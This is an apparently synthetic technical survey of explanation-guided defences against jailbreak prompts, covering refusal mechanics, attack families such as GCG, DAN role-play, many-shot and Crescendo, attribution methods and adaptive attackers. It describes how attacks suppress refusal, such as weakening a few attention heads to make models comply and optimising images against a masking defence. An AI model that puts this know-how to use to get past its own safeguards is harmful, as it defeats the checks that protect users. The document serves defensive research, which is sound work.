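# Explanation-guided defences against jailbreak prompts, and attackers who adapt to the explainer

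## How jailbreak prompts work and what an explanation could add

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies train their chatbots to turn down requests such as those for malware or help with violence, but users have found many ways round that training. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

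Explanation-guided defences assume that some of the words in a jailbreak prompt account for most of its effect. The defender uses an attribution method to score each word by how far it pushes the model towards answering, then refuses the prompt or weakens, deletes or replaces the high-scoring words. Whether this can work depends on how a model comes to refuse.

### Tokens, prediction and refusal

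A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

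Developers shape these probabilities in two stages, which *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) sets out formally. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights so that it gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. In alignment, they train the model on prompts paired with the replies they want, or on people's preferences between replies. Safety training is the part of alignment in which developers pair harmful requests with refusals.

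The resulting refusals are formulaic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1% of the replies from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A refusal is in this sense just a likely continuation of the prompt. Unless the developer adds a safety filter (a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or harmful), the model's tendency to refuse is the only safeguard against answering a harmful request.

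### The main families of jailbreak prompt

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, define a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model refuses and turns it into a different prompt; the attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request. (The judge has to compare the reply with the original, since the transformation may have changed the wording past recognition.)

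One kind of transformation leaves the request unchanged and adds a machine-optimised string. A program searches for a sequence of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply, and the result usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. A single GCG string can work on many requests and on several models.

Rewritten prompts stay in ordinary language. Some people write them by hand, often as role-play in which the model plays a character with no restrictions, as in the famous "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts for ChatGPT. Others use a second language model to revise the prompt based on the target model's replies. PAIR and TAP are two such methods often used in tests of defences.

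A third family, many-shot prompts, relies on length. The attacker fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. Other prompts disguise a request in code, in a cipher or in a language that safety training barely covered. Attacks such as Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, approach the harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns.

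*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older division of these attacks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit "competing objectives" by setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Others exploit "mismatched generalisation" by using kinds of input that pre-training covered and safety training did not. For a defence that works on words, though, where the effect lies in the prompt matters more than why the attack works. In an optimised string, the effect is concentrated in a compact block of odd tokens. In a role-play prompt it may be spread over several paragraphs of fluent prose, and in a many-shot prompt over dozens of dialogues, each of which may matter little.

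### Why the reply opens with agreement

Successful jailbreaks of very different kinds often produce replies that begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Qi and colleagues offer a reason. They compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

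The researchers then showed that the opening of a reply strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When they forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Conversely, when they fixed the opening tokens to those of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from almost never.

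Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to comply and then refuse. And if a model always opens with a refusal, training cannot penalise it for what it would have said after a different opening. Qi and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that attacks succeeded more often when the researchers supplied more of a harmful opening.

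The agreeing opening is therefore convenient to explain. In *Token Highlighter*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measure the probability that a model's reply will start with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and identify which tokens of the prompt are responsible. They can calculate this without a finished reply. However, a model also opens with agreement when asked for a cake recipe, so a high probability shows that the model is about to help but not whether it should.

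### What an explainer does

An explainer, or attribution method, assigns each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The simplest version, feature ablation, replaces one part with something neutral and records how far the output moves. If *f* is the output of interest and *X* the input, part *i* scores

score(i) = f(X) − f(X with part i replaced).

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a harmless example in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*. They prompted a model with "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and examined which parts of the prompt made it continue with golf, hiking and cooking. They used Shapley value sampling, a more careful relative of ablation. It starts from replacement text, restores the original phrases one at a time in many random orders, and averages the change each one makes.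 A positive score means the phrase made the output word more probable.

| Phrase in the prompt | Score for "golfing" | Score for "cooking" |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.26 |

The Florida town contributed most to the model's mention of golf, followed by the man's profession. His name counted against cooking, a learned association that a developer might want to know about. Miglani and colleagues scored whole phrases because a tokenizer may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and a score for half a word is hard to interpret.

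The two columns come from the same prompt and method, but they differ because each was computed to answer a different question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) states as a general rule that a score has no meaning until one has specified which output it explains and which parts of the text may receive credit. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French, and the scores explain the last word, *noir*. "Le chien est" gets most of the credit if the words the model has already written are eligible, but "black" gets it if only the prompt is. Jailbreak defences usually take the agreeing opening as the explained output (the quantity whose causes the explainer looks for) and score the words of the user's prompt. The flagged words are those that the explainer scores highest and the defence then acts on.

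### Harmful words and words that switch off refusal

The phrase "trigger word" is confusing in this literature because different researchers use it for words with opposite effects. A harmful word, such as "bomb", names something dangerous and generally makes a model more likely to refuse, while a refusal-suppressing word makes refusal less likely, whatever its meaning. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses "trigger words" for words that cause false refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use "refusal triggers" in a similar sense, for harmless wording, such as "can you help me", that safety training has tied to refusal because it occurred in harmful examples. The tokens that Hu and colleagues call "jailbreak-critical" instead make refusal less likely.

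Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured both effects. They took harmful prompts that eight models had all answered and added to each a single harm word unrelated to the request. Refusal rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. They then ranked 71,583 words on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, by how far each shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest. "Bomb" ranked lower, at the 97th percentile on one set of prompts and the 70th on another. Words that name a style or tone of writing ranked lowest. Ten of these lowered the refusal of harmful prompts by 18.6 points, compared with neutral words of the same length.

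The researchers had also tried to guess such words in advance. They picked 24, in six classes that seemed promising, but no class lowered refusal. So a refusal-suppressing word need not look suspicious, and people are poor at spotting one. This is a good reason to want an explainer, but a defender must be clear about whether it is finding words that suppress refusal or words that trigger it. Removing the alarming words from a jailbreak prompt may remove what would have made the model refuse. A filter that reacts to alarming words will also block a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake, an example from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues.

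A similar split appears inside the models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one pattern of internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. Optimised strings and ready-made templates generally weakened the refusal signal and sometimes left the harm signal high. Persuasive rewrites sometimes weakened the harm signal. In *HARC* (2026), a DAN prompt suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR's rewrites lowered the harm signal, and a request disguised as code suppressed both. If a rewrite makes the whole request register as harmless, an explainer may have no refusal-suppressing word to find.

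### Three assumptions

Every explanation-guided defence needs three things to be true. They can fail separately, so it is useful to give them names.

1. **Concentration.** A few words of the prompt produce most of the jailbreak effect.
2. **Ranking.** The explainer puts those words at the top of its list. An explanation is *faithful* when its high-scoring words really do cause the output.
3. **Recovery.** Disturbing the flagged words brings refusal back, and the same treatment leaves ordinary requests more or less intact.

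Some evidence suggests that a jailbreak's effect is concentrated in a few tokens. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a jailbroken model refuse again, and on a Llama model they needed six on average. But these were changes to the model's internal state at particular tokens, which are much more precise than deleting a word. In the later layers, the changes that restored refusal fell almost entirely on punctuation and on the markers that chat software inserts after the user's message. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with these markers and 58.9% without them. A defence that scores only the user's words would miss that part of the mechanism. What counts as "a few" tokens also varies, and Token Highlighter acts on a quarter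 of the tokens in each prompt.

For ranking, *Beyond Over-Refusal* compared three explainers with human annotations of the sensitive words in prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, and found accuracies between 0.71 and 0.82. That is encouraging, but the test covered words that cause refusal, which people can recognise and mark. Words that suppress refusal are harder to check this way, given how badly the hand-picked list did.

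Recovery means both stopping the attack and preserving the model's performance on harmless tasks, and a defender can achieve either at the expense of the other. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting tokens stopped many attacks but made the model noticeably worse at harmless tasks. Changing a prompt can also make a model less likely to refuse. When Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita replaced the word that most raised refusal in a prompt with a milder synonym, their models answered both harmless and harmful prompts more often.

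### What the attacker knows, and what the numbers measure

How well a defence works depends on who is attacking. Xu and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read replies, from white-box attackers, who have the model's weights and can compute its gradients (how the output would change with small changes to the input). Between these are attackers who develop their prompts on a similar open model, called a surrogate, and then use them on the target. Most published attacks need only black-box access, so anyone with an account can try them.

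An attacker may have access to the model without knowing how it is defended. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who has both the model and the deployed detector. Many explainers compute their scores from the model's own gradients, so a white-box attacker who learns which explainer a defence uses can run it too. A static test uses attack prompts made without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker designs attacks to get past the defence, so a good result on a static test does not show that the defence will stop one.

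Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, but they judge success differently. Xue and colleagues look for stock refusal phrases and count a reply without one as a success, while Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 judge whether the reply is harmful. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it counts a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack and misses a reply that apologises and then answers anyway. Chen notes that model judges also have faults, including biases from their training data. Success rates from papers that judge replies differently are therefore not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high rate may not work reliably from one run to the next, and that two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses.

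A defence that detects attacks needs two more measures. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it treats as attacks, and each of these is a false positive:

false positive rate = harmless prompts flagged ÷ all harmless prompts.

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks a day. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would catch 95 of the attacks but also flag 5,000 harmless prompts.

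Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combine detection and attack success by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If an attack works on the bare model 80% of the time and the detector catches 95% of attempts, 4% get through. This figure is accurate only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks at the same rate. If it mostly catches attempts that the model would have refused anyway, the true figure is higher.

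## Choosing what to explain and scoring each word

Before a defence can flag any words, its designer has to choose which output to explain and how to score each word's effect on it. The two choices are largely separate, since most scoring methods work with any output that is a single number. But even an accurate explainer will flag the wrong words if the designer picks the wrong output.

### Four outputs to explain

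The usual choice is the probability of an agreeing opening, which Hu and colleagues express as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of their fixed sentence *y* given the prompt *x*:

affirmation loss = −log p(y | x).

The loss is small when the model is likely to help, and computing it takes only one run of the model over the prompt and the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that the very start of the reply is the best place to look for signs of a jailbreak. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) put a short agreeable instruction in front of each prompt and measured how much that instruction contributed to the tokens of the reply. Its contribution to the first token alone separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones better than its contribution to the first five or ten tokens together.

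A fixed sentence is a narrow measure of agreement, though, because a model can agree in other words or start with a numbered list. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) instead uses eight opening words that suggest compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step", and eight that suggest refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot". It combines the model's scores for all 16 into one number. The refusal list includes "I", which is also how "I'd be glad to help" begins, so a word list can miss some agreement too.

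One can also explain the probability of a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tests how well the opening "I can't" represents refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 11,000 prompts whose replies a language model and human reviewers had labelled. About 88% of refusals began with it, and its probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had to add the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, because the tokenizer treats straight and curly apostrophes differently.

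Openings also vary with the reason for refusing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a small Qwen model that declines questions it cannot answer. The ten tokens most strongly tied to declining were all versions of the word "as". The researchers note that "an opener is a propensity, not a guarantee", and also have a judge check the replies.

In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025) instead explain a safety filter's output, the score that a small classifier gives to the label "safe". They reason that the tokens most responsible for a wrong "safe" verdict probably carry the attack. The filter is much smaller than the model it protects, so running it many times takes little compute, and the defender needs no access to the protected model. Its score also concerns harm and not just willingness to help. However, the flagged words explain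 the filter's verdict, not the model's behaviour, and a role-play prompt may jailbreak the chatbot through words that the filter ignores. Djema and colleagues recognise that attackers can target filters too, and test a second version that explains the answering model directly.

The third option is the meaning of the whole reply. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, object that scores based on exact output tokens treat a paraphrase as a different answer. Their method, ConceptX, converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measures how close it is to a target text *t*:

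v(S) = cos(embedding of the reply to S, embedding of t).

*S* is the set of prompt words left in place, and the cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The target can be the model's original reply, a reference text, or a single word such as "harmful". ConceptX scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs.

A more specific target helped ConceptX find the words behind an unwanted reply in one test but not in another. Amara and colleagues wrote instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and drew stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the gender itself as when it was the original reply. On jailbreak prompts to a Mistral model, deleting the top-scoring word from each prompt lowered the attack success rate from 46.3% to 28.1% when the target was the original reply, but only to 31.5%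 when it was "harmful".

ConceptX takes a lot of compute because the model has to write a new reply for every altered prompt. It can also miss small words that reverse the meaning of a sentence. In a test on film reviews, a method that scored every token did better than ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B, which the researchers attributed to that model's reliance on words such as "not" and "without". A jailbreak prompt that relies on negation could go undetected for the same reason.

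The last option is a measurement taken inside the model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers record the state at a fixed position for prompts that the model should refuse and for harmless ones, and subtract the averages:

r = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts.

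After scaling *r* to length one, the product *h* · *r* measures how strongly a state *h* points towards refusal. Adding a multiple of *r* to the state makes the model refuse more, and subtracting the part of the state that lies along *r* makes it refuse less. The product does not depend on how the model words its replies, but computing it requires white-box access. A single direction also leaves something out, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates. That paper computes a separate direction for each set of prompts.

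The part of the model being measured also matters. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmful requests that two Llama models refused with jailbroken versions that succeeded. Only 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct qualified, out of roughly 10,000 attack attempts. The refusal signal remained strong in the middle layers, but the successful attacks weakened a small group of early-layer attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. Suppressing just eight of these heads made the models answer over 95% of the requests they had previously refused.

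Yin and colleagues traced the weakening to the words of the attack template, but heads in the middle layers responded to those words even more strongly than to the plain request. A defender who explains the overall signal in the middle layers might therefore see no sign of an attack on refusal. Explaining the output of the weakened heads would point to the template.

### Six ways to score a word

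Each method below takes an output *f* to explain and a prompt *X* of *n* tokens. The methods differ in how much compute and what access they need, and some can miss an important word.

**Gradient size** is the cheapest method that takes account of the explained output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which *f* would change if one nudged each of those numbers. Hu and colleagues take the length of the gradient as the token's score:

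score(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log p(y | x)‖.

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens. The method needs the model's weights. Because the score is a length, it is never negative, so a word that strongly suppresses agreement scores as high as one that strongly encourages it. This matters for jailbreaks because "bomb" could be flagged in a prompt that the model answers despite that word. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same score to documents that a model retrieves, to find false answers that an attacker has planted there.

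A defender without the weights can only estimate a gradient, by changing the prompt slightly and observing the replies. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) describes a detector that does this with at most N × (P + 1) queries, where *N* is the number of replies sampled for each version of the prompt and *P* is the number of altered copies. With ten of each, the detector would use up to 110 queries to produce one number for the whole prompt, not a score for each word.

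**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses a different weakness. A gradient describes only tiny changes around the actual prompt, so it can be close to zero when the output has levelled off, even if a word was essential for getting there. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline X′, such as a prompt made of padding tokens, moves in a straight line to the real prompt and adds up the gradients on the way:

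score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(X′ + t(X − X′)) dt.

In practice, one computes the gradient at *m* points along the line, which takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes. The scores are signed and add up to f(X) − f(X′), the difference in f between the prompt and the baseline. One objection is that the points between the prompt and the baseline correspond to no actual text, so part of each score comes from inputs the model never receives in normal use.

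**Leaving one word out** is the feature ablation described earlier. It takes n + 1 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each copy with a word removed. It needs only the value of *f*, so a service that reports output token probabilities is enough.

**LIME** removes several words at once. It makes *K* copies of the prompt with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. If zᵢ is 1 when word *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimise

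Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]² + Ω(w),

where the sum runs over the copies. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The weight wᵢ is the score of word *i*. LIME takes *K* runs, and *K* has to grow with the length of the prompt if the weights are to be stable. As *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) explains, LIME and the related method SHAP both treat the model as a black box and differ mainly in how they choose π and Ω. (The paper's main subject is how to build a classifier that misleads them both.)

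**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. SHAP applies them to models. The score of a token is its average contribution over all the sets of other tokens that it could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out token *i*, and v(S) is the output being explained when only the tokens in *S* keep their original wording. The factorials weight the sets so that the sum equals the average over random orders described earlier. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference in output between the prompt and the baseline.

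There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets for each token, so an exact calculation for a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs. Researchers therefore use sampling. Djema and colleagues draw random orders and average the results, which gives an unbiased estimate, but halving its error takes four times as many samples. For a 200-token prompt, 100 random orders would take about 20,000 runs, compared with 201 for leaving out one token at a time. Scoring phrases instead of tokens reduces the number of runs.

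Djema and colleagues describe their filter-based defence as needing two forward passes. That counts the filter's runs before and after the deletion but not the runs that SHAP needs to produce the scores, so the figure understates the cost. (They found SHAP much better than ablation at locating optimised strings.)

Methods that remove words also depend on what replaces them. Deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical prompt, and the model may react to the broken grammar. ConceptX can therefore replace the word with a neutral alternative generated by another language model, or with an antonym. In the jailbreak test, however, deleting the top-scoring word lowered the attack success rate to 24.2% when the scores came from plain deletion, compared with 28.1% when they came from neutral replacements.

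**Attention weights** are a by-product of running the model. At each position *i*, an attention head computes how much to take from each earlier position *j*:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the internal state at position *i*, W_QK is a matrix learned in training, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. To score a prompt, one can average over heads the weights from the last position to each token. This takes one forward pass, but a weight shows only how much a head reads from a token. The head then passes on the weight multiplied by W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV is a second learned matrix, and this product can push towards refusal or away from it. The weight alone does not show which, and it is the same whatever output one wants to explain. The fuller calculation measures each token's share of the head's output along the refusal direction, which gives a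 signed score.

### When two parts do the same job

Suppose a prompt has three parts. The model opens its reply by agreeing with probability 0.9 if part A or part B is present, and 0.1 if both are missing. Part C has no effect.

When any one part is left out, A or B remains, so the probability stays at 0.9. All three parts score 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which makes A and B look as unimportant as C.

A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the parts can be added. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Part C scores 0. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference in probability between the full prompt and an empty one.

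The gradient methods need a version of the example where parts can be partly present. Let *a* and *b* run from 0 to 1 and set f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab). The gradient for *a* is 0.8(1 − b), which is zero when both parts are fully present. Integrated gradients averages this gradient along the line a = b = t from t = 0 to t = 1, where it equals 0.8(1 − t), and gives *a* a score of 0.4.

| Method | Model runs for *n* tokens | Access needed | Scores for A, B, C |
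|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, *m* steps | *m* forward, *m* backward | Weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Leaving one word out | n + 1 | Output probabilities | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME, *K* copies | K | Output probabilities | 0.4, 0.4, 0 if all copies count equally |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | Output probabilities | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Shapley values, *m* orders | about m × n | Output probabilities | Close to 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
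| Attention weights | 1 forward | Internal state | Depends on the model |

LIME's scores for A and B move towards zero as it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original prompt, because those copies usually still contain A or B.

Shapley values identify the right parts here, but a defence that deletes only the top-scoring part still fails. With A gone, B keeps the probability at 0.9. The score of 0.4 is a share of the credit and does not predict the effect of deletion. If the model instead agrees only when A and B are both present, the Shapley values are again 0.4, 0.4 and 0, but deleting either part brings the probability down to 0.1. Only running the model again after the deletion distinguishes the two cases.

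Real jailbreak prompts, especially many-shot prompts, can be redundant in this way. A defender can act on many words at once, as Token Highlighter does, or repeatedly delete the top-scoring word and recompute the scores. In the example, once A is deleted, removing B lowers the probability by 0.8, so even the simplest method gives B a high score.

### Recomputing the scores after each change

Kumar and Ahuja built LOCA around this kind of repetition. LOCA searches for the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal. They started with pairs of prompts, each consisting of a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that succeeded. The pairs came from a collection of 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. They used four models: two versions of Google's Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen.

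Their explained output is the gap between the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to the original request, pₒ, and to the jailbreak, pⱼ:

KL(pₒ ‖ pⱼ) = Σ pₒ(t) × log[pₒ(t) / pⱼ(t)],

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. This is zero when the predictions are the same, and it avoids having to choose a particular opening. To keep the changes interpretable, LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks the internal state into thousands of "concepts". Each concept is a direction in the internal state that ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text.

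Each candidate change takes one concept at one token and sets its strength to the value found in the refused prompt. LOCA estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient along the concept by the size of the change. This estimate has a sign, unlike the length of a gradient. LOCA then makes the change that should close the gap most, recomputes all the estimates and chooses again. The estimates correlated well with the true effects overall (0.81), but were less accurate in the earliest layers.

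Llama needed the fewest changes, six to eight on average, before its reply again began with the first token of the refusal. The larger Gemma model needed about nine, Qwen ten and the smaller Gemma twelve, though in some models this worked only from the middle layers onward. Two earlier methods, which average their gradients over all tokens and choose all their changes at once, generally failed even with 20 changes. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its token-by-token scoring or its recomputation, which suggests that interactions like those in the three-part example also matter in real prompts.

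In one case study, a prompt told Llama to act in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal by strengthening a concept that responds to harmful requests and weakening one linked to requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had hidden the harm and made the request look like a programming task. In an earlier layer, the explanation took five changes and was harder to follow. The last one strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which they could not explain.

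LOCA has to pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request. Random pairing worked about as well as the scheme Kumar and Ahuja designed, which is another reason for caution. They suspect that most tokens of the original request carry similar safety signals. If so, where a change is made matters more than which token supplies the replacement.

LOCA is a research tool and not yet a defence, because it needs the original harmful request, which an attacker does not provide. It also takes about seven seconds for 20 changes, compared with two for the earlier methods. Its results can still be used to check faster explainers.

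### When harmful and harmless replies begin alike

LOCA measures success by the first token, which sometimes fails. In 10.0% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of the smaller Gemma model's, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. The gap between the predictions is then very small from the start, so there is almost nothing to explain. Kumar and Ahuja give two examples in which both replies began with "I". In one, the jailbroken model wrote a stock refusal and then answered anyway. In the other, the "I" was a Roman numeral at the start of a list.

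They consider the problem tolerable because it is uncommon and concentrated in a few jailbreak methods, which makes it predictable. That is reasonable for research into known attacks, but less reassuring for a defence, since an adaptive attacker can choose one of those methods.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically in *Localize and Neutralize* why shared first tokens cause problems. They study models that accept both images and text, and attackers who alter an image almost invisibly so that the model follows hidden instructions. When the researchers blanked out a sliding window of image tokens, the attack failed at only a few narrow positions. Their defence therefore scores the image tokens and replaces the highest-scoring 5% with zeros.

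The obvious score is the gradient of the first output token's probability. If the model computes a raw score zₜ for each possible token *t* and turns these into probabilities π(t), then the gradient for the chosen token τ is

∇ log π(τ) = ∇z_τ − Σ π(t) ∇zₜ.

When the model is almost certain of τ, π(τ) is close to 1 and the sum nearly equals ∇z_τ, so the two terms nearly cancel and every image token scores close to zero. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that if the model would also have begun with τ on the clean image, the gradients for the clean and altered images differ only by an amount proportional to the size of the alteration. The ranking then mostly reflects why the model tends to start with that word, and contains little information about the attack.

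The proof assumes small changes to the image's embeddings, so it does not apply directly to text, where an attacker may replace the whole prompt. The cancellation still occurs in text, because it depends only on the model being nearly certain of its first token.

Their alternative is to explain an internal state. They take h₁, the vector in the last layer from which the model predicts the first token, and score each image token by how strongly it affects the vector's length:

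s(j) = ‖∇ⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖.

A second theorem states that this ranks the tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's entire target reply, which the defender does not know. However, the proof assumes that the later tokens depend on h₁ mainly through changes along the direction in which h₁ already points. A trained model need not satisfy this assumption, so the tests are stronger evidence than the theorem.

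The tests compared the two scores, each followed by the same masking step. The last two rows cover published jailbreaks that steer how the reply begins, tested on the model Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Attack | Success rate with first-token score | Success rate with hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens differ | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| First tokens match | 30.91% | 24.55% |
| UltraBreak | 13.08% | 7.88% |
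| JPS | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The hidden-state score was better whenever the attack controlled the opening, while matching first tokens let about a quarter of attacks through. The first-token score still did better than the theory suggests. Without a defence, UltraBreak succeeded 71.54% of the time and JPS 97.69%, so a ranking that was supposed to be uninformative stopped most attempts. This is probably because real models are less certain of their first token than the proof assumes.

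On the broader set of hidden-instruction attacks, the defence reduced average success rates from above 90% to below 2% on three models. It needs one partial forward and backward pass, which raised the average time per answer from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. The paper's main text reports virtually no loss of ability, but an appendix shows a fall from 62.3 to 56.8 on a general test of image understanding. A further test examined the assumption that an attack must rely on the highest-scoring tokens. Attackers who knew about the defence and optimised their images with the masking in place succeeded 19.09% of the time at one level of alteration and 31.82% at a higher one, compared with 0.91% and 0% for attackers who ignored it.

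The first token is even less informative in reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed, so part of the decision to refuse is made in the chain, after the prompt has ended.

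For one harmful request, the researchers collected five opening sentences from the reasoning of a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All five began with "Okay, so" and had nearly the same meaning. The researchers had the model continue from each opening 15 times and rated its compliance from 0 to 1. The average was 0.98 for one opening and 0.00 for another. They had chosen prompts where the chain of thought decided the outcome, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B settled on an answer more gradually. Still, an explainer that uses the first token the model writes would be working from "Okay" for all five openings.

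A defender could instead explain the start of the final reply, after the reasoning. The flagged words would depend on which chain of thought the model produced, and averaging over several chains would multiply the computation. Explaining an internal state instead helps less than it does with ordinary chatbots. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the reasoning models, compliance with harmful requests rose less reliably than in models without a chain of thought, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%.

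## Using the scores to detect an attack

The scores can also help a defence judge a prompt as a whole. If attacks produce a different pattern of scores from ordinary prompts, a classifier can learn the difference, and the defence can then refuse, block or clean the input. The explainer doesn't have to score every word correctly, as long as the overall pattern differs.

### Shapley patterns in altered text

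Researchers first tried this on text classifiers, such as programs that label a film review as positive or negative. An attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms, which changes the program's label but keeps the meaning the same for a human reader. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, borrowed a technique from image recognition. They computed Shapley values for the classifier's output and trained a second classifier on them to recognise altered text. It did better than the best earlier detector on two benchmarks, needed few training examples, and in some cases worked on a new dataset without retraining.

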